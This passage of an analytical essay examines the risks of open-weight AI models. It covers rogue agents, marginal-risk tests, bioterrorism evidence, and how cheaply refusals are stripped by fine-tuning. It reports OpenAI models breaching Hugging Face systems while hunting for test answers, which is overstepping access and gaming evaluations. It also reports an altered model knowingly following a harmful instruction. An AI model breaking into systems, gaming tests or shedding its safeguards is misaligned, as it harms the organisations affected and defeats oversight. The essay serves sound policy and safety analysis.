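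If this is right, companies matter more than amateurs whether or not they can control their AIs. Companies that keep control can use their AIs to hold off weaker rogue ones. If they lose control, their own AIs are the most dangerous in the world, and Mara's adds little to the danger. Alexander makes this second point, saying that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights aren't undermining control that the big companies already have. He thinks that if the companies did solve alignment, they would have about six months to warn people and prepare, and defenders would keep the advantage afterwards.

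The defence could also fail even if the companies control their own AIs. Byrnes examined this possibility in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He asks whether careful groups with powerful AIs could protect everyone from one careless group, and is mostly pessimistic. It is often easier to destroy something than to protect it. Careful people also want their AIs to obey the law and respect other people's property, while a rogue AI can steal, lie and blackmail. And people who don't fully trust their own AI will keep checking its work, which slows it down.

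If a company's AI discovers copies of Mara's agent on servers in another country, it may be able to break in and delete them, but the company would be committing a crime. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* raises similar difficulties. Automated defenders might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, which creates new risks, and protecting people from AI manipulation might mean reading their private messages. The paper adds that companies may not build such defences unless governments pay them to, and that AIs that are hard to control would be hard to use for defence.

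The person whose post started the "lols" exchange thought Byrnes had overstated the advantage AI would give attackers, and expected it to help attackers and defenders about equally. The balance probably differs between kinds of harm. In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, Shlegeris says that giving weak actors much more power to do harm is a huge problem only if AI doesn't also greatly strengthen other people's defences. His standard example of a case where it might not is terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. So his confidence that controlled AIs can defend against rogue AIs doesn't imply that he thinks they would stop every human attacker.

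Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", goes further. Dickson had complained, in the second post of his series on open models, that this scenario of AI rapidly automating AI research left such models out. Kokotajlo replied, stressing that he wasn't confident, that a minor developer might in 2028 publish a model as good as the best of early 2027. By then, he said, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. It would probably find any terrorists using the open model to build a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it failed to find them. He also doubted that many groups wanted to make such a weapon, and said he would worry a lot more if someone could show him ten that did and lacked only the knowledge an AI could supply.

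Dickson asked why a rogue AI with the abilities of 2027 should be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone could run one. The answer must be that defenders would have more advanced AI by then, and how much more advanced depends on the speed of progress. If AI research were running at five times its present pace, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate, instead of six months with no speed-up. People who expect very rapid progress therefore have much more reason to dismiss the danger from open models than people who don't, even if they agree on how many months those models lag behind.

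In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson objects that Kokotajlo's defence amounts to watching most users of open models across the world, with military force in reserve. He argues that no country could impose that alone, even with the technology, and that few AI leaders would publicly ask for it. This objection applies mainly to catching attackers in advance, and less to defences such as better treatments or more secure software. His objection about timing is harder to answer. In February 2026 he thought leading models were already showing signs that they could help people make biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences was "nowhere to be found". Even if Kokotajlo is right about 2028, people could be unprotected until then.

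## The view that open models add little risk and help defenders

Dickson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether stronger AIs would protect people from a dangerous open model, but both assume that such a model would give an attacker something new. Supporters of open weights question that assumption. Suppose Mara asks her altered model how to steal passwords and it tells her. If a search engine, an older open model or a closed model she had tricked would have told her the same thing, then publishing her model's weights made little difference. People who protect passwords can also download the model.

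Proponents of this view argue that critics of open models often show only that a model will discuss an attack, when they need to show that open weights make the attack more likely or worse. Few proponents think models could never become dangerous.

### The test of marginal risk

The best-known version of this argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (Foundation models are large general models that people adapt to many uses.) They assess marginal risk, measured against closed models or older technology, in six steps:

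1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm would exist without open models.
3. Find out what already protects people from it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those protections.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the protections, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

The third step matters, for example, when a model can write convincing scam emails. Email filters catch some scams whether a person or a machine wrote them, so fluent text alone doesn't prove that more people will lose money.

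Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps incomplete. The study of scam emails described the threat clearly but didn't examine whether open models could help anyone get past existing filters. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it shows neither that open models increase the risk nor that they are safe.

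They then worked through two cases themselves.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used photo editors and face-swapping programs |
| Existing protection | Defenders use similar tools and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home computers |
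| What open models add | No known case of malicious use | Images of chosen people, with much less skill; documented victims |
| Room for better protection | Good, since defenders can use AI on their own systems | Poor, since nobody can recall the models |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The image case makes Mara's lack of skill less reassuring. Somebody has to know how to fine-tune the model, but once that person publishes the result, everyone else can use it. The favourable verdict on software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions need checking again with each generation of models.

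The test is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Kapoor and colleagues say it can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They limit it to deliberate misuse and explicitly exclude AI takeover, which they call speculative. It therefore applies to the assisted attack but gives almost no guidance on the runaway agent or the spoiled model.

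The risk attributed to an open model also depends on what it is compared with. By January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared, there was broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. OpenAI later used this measure to justify releasing model weights. But the report called for companies or regulators to decide first how much total risk they would tolerate. If each release were 5 per cent riskier than the last, fifteen releases would roughly double the risk, even though each increase would look small. Marginal risk also depends on the safeguards on closed models. An equally capable open model adds little risk while those safeguards are easy to get around, but the same model would add more if they improved.

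The added harm is also hard to measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that researchers struggle to track where open models spread and how people use them. A low number of recorded attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can review users' requests.

### What stops an attacker

Even if a model gives Mara information she couldn't easily find elsewhere, it might not help her much. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that anyone who wants to ban open models because of biological weapons must show both that people can't easily get the information another way and that missing information is a large part of what stops them. With atomic bombs, for example, governments can control refined uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If knowledge makes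 up only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model can reduce the difficulty by at most that much.

This arithmetic is a bit misleading, because an attacker has to overcome every obstacle. A model could greatly help someone who has the materials and the practical skill but lacks one piece of knowledge, while someone like Mara, who lacks all three, might gain nothing from it.

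The history of Aum Shinrikyo supports 1a3orn's main point. This Japanese cult came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's repeated attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody, even though several members accidentally exposed themselves.

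In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues used accounts from key members of the cult to work out what had gone wrong. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, he said, a person with suitable training can follow a recipe. The cult did succeed with sarin, a nerve agent, and its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

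Bleek thinks the biological programme had so many problems that solving one would probably have left the cult stuck at the next. This is fairly strong evidence that a few good answers from a chatbot would not have been enough. But this is one very unusual case, and Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a later group might do better. A patient adviser could also have corrected some of the mistakes. One paper that 1a3orn reviewed suggested that a chatbot might have cleared up a misunderstanding by the cult's lead scientist, though it left open whether chatbots teach this kind of knowledge better than search engines.

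The cult also had problems that had little to do with knowledge. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the head of the cult, and they shelved the work several times because police activity frightened them. They still kept returning to it for years, and a bored person who removes a model's refusals one weekend probably won't be that persistent.

Neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Scott Alexander expects that a small attack would provoke a strong response, but that would require somebody to recognise it as an attack.

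### Whether an unskilled person can direct a skilled machine

A more capable model might do the work itself, so Mara wouldn't need the knowledge or the skill. 1a3orn doubted this too. In one experiment, researchers had connected GPT-4 to 17 chemistry tools designed by experts. 1a3orn wrote that anyone who could set up such a system probably wouldn't need the model. Someone who doesn't understand the task can't easily choose the tools or recognise a wrong answer.

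The objection was strong in 2023, but it gets weaker as models do more of the setup. It also assumes that each user has to build the system, but one expert could build it and give it to everyone else, as with the fake images. Checking the work is a more lasting difficulty, at least outside software. A model can test a program it has written by running it, but Mara may not discover that physical instructions were wrong until they fail, and may not understand why.

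In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk, because the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. But they warn that once one person has altered a model, others can pass the altered version to many users. This weakens the argument when those users can rent the computing power or use a smaller model for the same task.

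Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of added risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase the risk more than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Two of the most careful works on marginal risk therefore exclude the outcome that worries Dickson most.

### A dispute over the evidence on bioterrorism

1a3orn's essay mainly attacked the evidence people were giving policymakers. It examined the sources on biological risk that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cited when it argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. Some citations led to statements by AI companies, which gave conclusions without the underlying data. Another led to an overview whose author called the risks largely speculative.

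Only one cited work was an experiment on whether chatbots could help non-experts. Students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got worrying answers. But no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't measure what the chatbots added. A later study using an altered open model also lacked this comparison. One of its authors acknowledged in a reply under the post that some of the criticism was justified.

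1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had funded most of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might have paid for "science" to support a ban it already wanted. The evidence for this is much weaker. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of a funded organisation could recall only one time when the funder had asked it to do specific work. 1a3orn had also relied on a paper arguing that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making such weapons, and a commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute behind it.

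Several commenters thought 1a3orn had chosen the wrong target. Seger and colleagues had said in a footnote that they weren't claiming existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the paper blurred that difference by recommending action soon because of distant risks.

One supporter of open source called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument in the long run, because AI is becoming useful for nearly everything. The supporter argued that paper and electric light are also useful in a weapons laboratory, yet nobody bans them, and wanted evidence that AI helped weapon-makers more than it helped people in general. Someone else replied that the comparison should be between attackers and defenders. That seems to me the right test of danger, because a technology that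 helps everyone can still help attackers more than defenders.

Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation involved in the experiments, said that researchers hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that if people want laws passed based on secret information, the reasoning they do show must be beyond reproach. Researchers have since run trials with proper comparison groups, so the lack of a search-engine group in the earlier experiments is no longer a good reason to dismiss the whole field.

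Thinking in marginal terms does not always favour release, either. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It roughly estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people according to the post. An added one-in-300 chance each year of a pandemic that deadly would give the same figure. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how a release could add a large risk even if almost every would-be attacker failed.

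### Open models in the hands of defenders

Most people who download open models mean no harm, and some of them protect others. But one successful attack can outweigh millions of harmless uses, so good intentions aren't enough. Well-meaning users also have to be able to use the models to protect people.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one in July 2026 to investigate how an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days,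 without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the attacker was a set of OpenAI's own models, which were looking for answers to tests that OpenAI was giving them. An open model helped to clean up the damage that the closed developer's models had done.

This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders and that open weights are a practical solution, but weaker evidence that open weights help defenders overall. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and providers could reduce the problem by giving trusted security teams special access. Hugging Face also had engineers who could run a large model in an emergency, which Mara's insurance office doesn't have.

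### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after that disclosure, technology companies published the letter that Alexander mentions to urge US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version, published on 24 July with 25 signatories. According to the newsletter *Cui Bono*, more than 270 had signed within two weeks. Microsoft's later copy adds Google, Amazon and others as signatories.

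The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, perhaps without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as open-source programmers find and fix each other's bugs.

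The comparison with software suits honest users, who want the repaired version, but it works poorly for misuse because an attacker can keep using the old weights. The letter's only specific example of defence is cybersecurity, where a defender can often fix a flaw quickly. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for fraud but for catastrophes would mean waiting until the first one had happened.

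Dario Amodei didn't sign. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do little to reduce misuse, because the people he worried about were unlikely to run legitimate US businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights.

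He did consider open models potentially riskier than closed ones because of the lack of control, an issue Dickson had complained his earlier essay ignored. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might take part because biological weapons threaten it too. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

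Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let attackers turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are a reason to doubt his claim about attackers, at least for today's models and amateurs, but not his claim about how long a defence would take.

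The two sides are closer than their public dispute suggested, since both oppose a general ban. They disagree about what should happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Amodei would require tests before release, and if failing them had consequences, some weights would never be released. The signatories would allow release by default and respond to harm if it occurred.

### Who stands to gain

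Both positions suit the businesses of the people who hold them. Lü Qian (2026) wrote in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models, and that it had announced plans to spend $26 billion on developing them over five years. Microsoft rents out computers to run them, Meta can use free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions, and investment firms back start-ups that can't afford to train their own. The more academic literature has such ties too. Kapoor and colleagues included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues.

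Anthropic makes its money from closed models and was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The dispute had flared up after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield US companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. *Cui Bono* observed that his alternatives would also help Anthropic, because limits on chips and distillation protect its investment in training.

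But self-interest is a poor guide to what each company will do. On 25 July, Lü attributed OpenAI's absence from the letter to its dependence on closed models and its planned share sale, but OpenAI signed that same weekend.

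## What a non-expert can change in an open model on purpose

OpenAI had already published the weights of its own model, gpt-oss, when it signed that letter. It released them in August 2025, after its researchers had tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. Their study distinguishes removing a model's refusals, so that it uses its existing abilities for anyone who asks, from giving it dangerous abilities it didn't have before. People often confuse these two changes, and the difference is directly relevant to the second condition, that a non-expert can alter the weights in a dangerous way.

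Mara made only the first change. Her model would answer more questions on Sunday than on Friday, but the change added no new knowledge. That might be enough if the model she downloaded already contained the knowledge needed to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise she would have to add that knowledge through training, which is much harder.

### Why refusals come off easily

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. Later training shapes how it answers and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The weights store both the knowledge and the tendency to refuse, so anyone who has them can change them until the model stops refusing, and it will still have most of its knowledge.

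Anthropic's researchers tested this in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the original model refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. The altered version refused only about 3 per cent and 2 per cent on two of the three sets of requests, and its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. In one exchange, it recognised the risks of a harmful instruction and then followed it anyway.

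Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training often defeat current safeguards, including methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Those methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a tiny amount of unrelated training has broken some of the best of them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last better, because there is less to recover.

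### What removal costs and how common it is

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware, using publicly available software that automates the job (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security group, found that altered models would answer questions about biological weapons and malware. They tested whether the models would answer, not whether the answers were correct or more useful than a search engine.

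Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that this once took a more informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person". Three months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still predicted that many users would lack the skill or the incentive. Its prediction about skill is now outdated, but many users probably still lack the incentive, since most people have little use for a model that will help with a crime.

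The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people. In May, the US broadcaster NPR separately counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

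These models run on private computers, so there is only anecdotal evidence of what people do with them. Several people on X said they used them to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worried less about the information than about how cheerfully some altered models encourage a user's violent plans. He imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. If he is right, an altered model might strengthen a person's motive. Chan and colleagues had assumed that cheap fine-tuning would leave motive unchanged.

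Larger models cost more to alter, but not much more. Anthropic's researchers, who had no earlier experience with the method they used, spent about $4,400 on computing to alter GLM-5.3, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that sum was for a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3-Flash, which still refused 14 per cent of requests afterwards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. These accounts conflict on which model cost what. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a fine-tuning test on Kimi K2.5, another large Chinese model, that used less than $500 of computing. A determined person with an ordinary salary could pay any of these sums.

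Anthropic's team were security specialists, so we can't infer from their lack of practice with one method how Mara would have managed. She might not have needed to alter the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the original account of the Anthropic test, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time, and some of these techniques left the weights untouched.

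In other tests, the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks set by the security firm Irregular, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks. These results are hard to reconcile with a refusal rate above 90 per cent. The likeliest explanation seems to be that the models mostly refuse requests that sound criminal and treat technical tasks as ordinary work.

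### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version

Before gpt-oss, developers of open models usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure, because it describes the model as released and a determined attacker will change it. Wallace and colleagues therefore modified the larger of the two gpt-oss models as such an attacker would.

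OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker very different from Mara, with technical expertise, good systems for training models, the ability to collect specialised material, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To find out how far, the researchers used the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

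The researchers used malicious fine-tuning first to remove the model's refusals and then to try to add skill in biology and hacking. After one extra round of training to remove refusals, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialised material, some of it prepared with outside experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

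OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself. The researchers left it out because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. They may well have been right, but because of this omission we can learn little from the study about the runaway agent.

They compared the result with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with unaltered open models from three Chinese developers. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

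| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
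| Outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every time | Not compared |

The model's biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the missing refusals and the web browser. On the long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had made extra training material for that weakness. The training therefore had a much larger effect where refusals had been hiding knowledge than where the model lacked the skill.

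The hacking results fit this pattern. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. The browser hardly helped, and extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or giving up on a promising approach too soon, which have little to do with hacking.

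An attacker could also let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code in private, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for some caution. But its researchers had better tools for the job than almost any attacker would have. They also reported, awkwardly for the company, that the altered model almost never refused requests and was generally the most capable open model they tested in biology.

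### How much has changed since then

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which was the safer error when deciding whether to release it. But the study doesn't show how dangerous the other models could have become with the same fine-tuning. The researchers also acknowledged that they had fairly little training material and only basic tools, and that training on more raw text might have added knowledge that their approach couldn't. They measured the altered model's test scores but didn't test what novices could do with it.

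A bigger limitation is that the models of late 2026 are far stronger. In OpenAI's study, every model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. About a year later, according to Reuters, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The simulations were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the change is still large. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of such abilities.

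GLM-5.3 achieved these results without fine-tuning. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, solved none of the tasks, while GLM-5.3, released in August, solved 4 out of 100. By waiting those two months for Z.ai's next release, a non-expert could have gained more hacking ability than OpenAI's experts gained by training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles. Removing refusals also does more harm as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between versions with and without safeguards is wider for larger models.

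The newer tests don't show what a skilled team could add to a model this strong. Anthropic's researchers repeated only the first half of OpenAI's study, removing GLM-5.3's refusals without trying to teach it anything. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in 2026 and found the open ones four to seven months behind, but it didn't tune them for the tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the results may slightly understate what the open models can do as a result.

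It's hard to guess whether specialised training would achieve more or less in a full repeat of OpenAI's study. General clumsiness held gpt-oss back, and newer models are less clumsy, so the training might now achieve more. But it might achieve less if developers have already taught their models most of what it could add.

### What Mara can get ready-made

Mara doesn't have to remove the refusals herself. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Tse and colleagues describe four types of people who might misuse an open model:

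- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on whatever others have published.
- Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to those of an AI developer.

Mara has only an ordinary user's training, but the automated software now lets her do a little of what used to take a skilled developer.

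At the end of August 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto made this even easier by launching a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) quotes the company's promise of AI that "doesn't say no". Customers can use it through a web browser, and SC Media reported that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. One of the founders argued that defenders need such a model to imitate attackers quickly, and some security firms do find these tools valuable. With a service like this, Mara wouldn't need to find hardware. But it also restores some of the control that open weights remove, because the company could monitor her requests and close her account if it chose to.

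Models that have already been trained in dangerous skills are harder to find than models with their refusals removed. Someone would have to pay for the training, succeed, and then release the model. OpenAI did not publish its altered models. A criminal group that had spent a million dollars on one would probably keep it too, whereas a hobbyist who has spent an evening removing refusals loses nothing by sharing the result.

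Mara could also get the dangerous ability in a less obvious way. Wallace and colleagues point out that it can be a by-product of harmless training in science or security. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in its customers' software and publishes it, and somebody else removes the refusals and uploads the new version. Mara now has a model with both changes, though perhaps neither the company nor the uploader wanted to help an attacker.

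In the argument from numbers, *N* is the number of people who could run a capable model without refusals, and it is already very large. The chance *p* that any one of them causes a disaster depends mostly on what the original developer taught the model, and much less on anything these users can do to it.

### Whether the largest models are out of reach

People cannot alter the strongest open models in minutes on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store. Tse and colleagues worry mainly about well-resourced actors because such models require so much money and expertise. Tom's Hardware estimates that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take something like eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and suggests that the danger is harder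 to bring about than Anthropic implies.

Mara could rent the chips, however. Tom's Hardware quotes $3.79 an hour for each one, so eight would cost about $30 an hour, or roughly $1,450 for a whole weekend. The article's estimate for 100 million tokens (the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes) is higher, at $8,422 and eleven and a half days, but it is based on a total of 100 tokens a second. Chips like these can work on many requests at once, so a person who could split up the job would pay much less per token.

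Using a model that someone else runs can be even cheaper. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash combine known software flaws into a working attack, which took the model eight hours and a human 20 minutes. They estimated the cost at $20.40, using Z.ai's prices. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, also notes that cloud providers run open models for customers, so customers don't need to manage any machines. The provider decides which version to run, so customers who want an altered one may have to find a less careful company or rent machines and run it themselves.

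Cost is therefore a weak barrier for one person who wants a strong model for a few days, but a bigger one for someone who wants to run many agents for a long time. At the same rate, running one eight-chip machine for a year would cost about $265,000, and running a thousand would cost about $265 million.

Running a huge model probably takes less expertise than it used to, too, though how much less is uncertain. To run one on rented chips, Mara would have to move very large files, install the right software and fix a series of errors. AI coding assistants are well suited to this, because each step either works or produces an error message that they can read. She could get quite far by following their instructions without understanding them.

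This kind of help is less useful for adding dangerous skill, because a training run can finish without errors and still teach the model nothing. Someone has to know what the model lacks, choose material that would teach it, and judge whether the new answers are better. AI can do part of this, and OpenAI's team used o3 to produce some of their biology material. But they already knew what they were looking for, and Wallace and colleagues thought assembling some of the material took more expertise than a novice would likely have. If Mara asked a chatbot to write training examples in a field she had never studied, she would have no good way of telling whether her model had become more skilled or only sounded that way.

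## How well-meant fine-tuning can produce a harmful model

Mara could also make a model more dangerous without meaning to. Suppose she fine-tunes one on her office's old letters so that it will draft new ones in the same style. Even though the letters are harmless, the training may weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned both on widely used collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the developers' rules forbid, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. After training on one of the collections, the share of answers with the worst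 rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. The other collections had similar effects. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples did much more damage, raising the share to 80 per cent or more.

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might partly erase the models' safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless. Careless training settings, which amateurs may be more likely to choose, made the problem worse. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to about 20 per cent, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

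Those models are long out of date, but the same thing happens when people train newer models to act as agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models to use websites, using records of harmless tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate rose from 2 to 22 per cent on ordinary web tasks and from 24 to 62 per cent on harmful ones, while its refusals fell from 32 to 8 per cent. The other two models refused slightly more often after training, yet they completed at least twice as many harmful web tasks as before. Much of that increase must have come from getting better at using websites.

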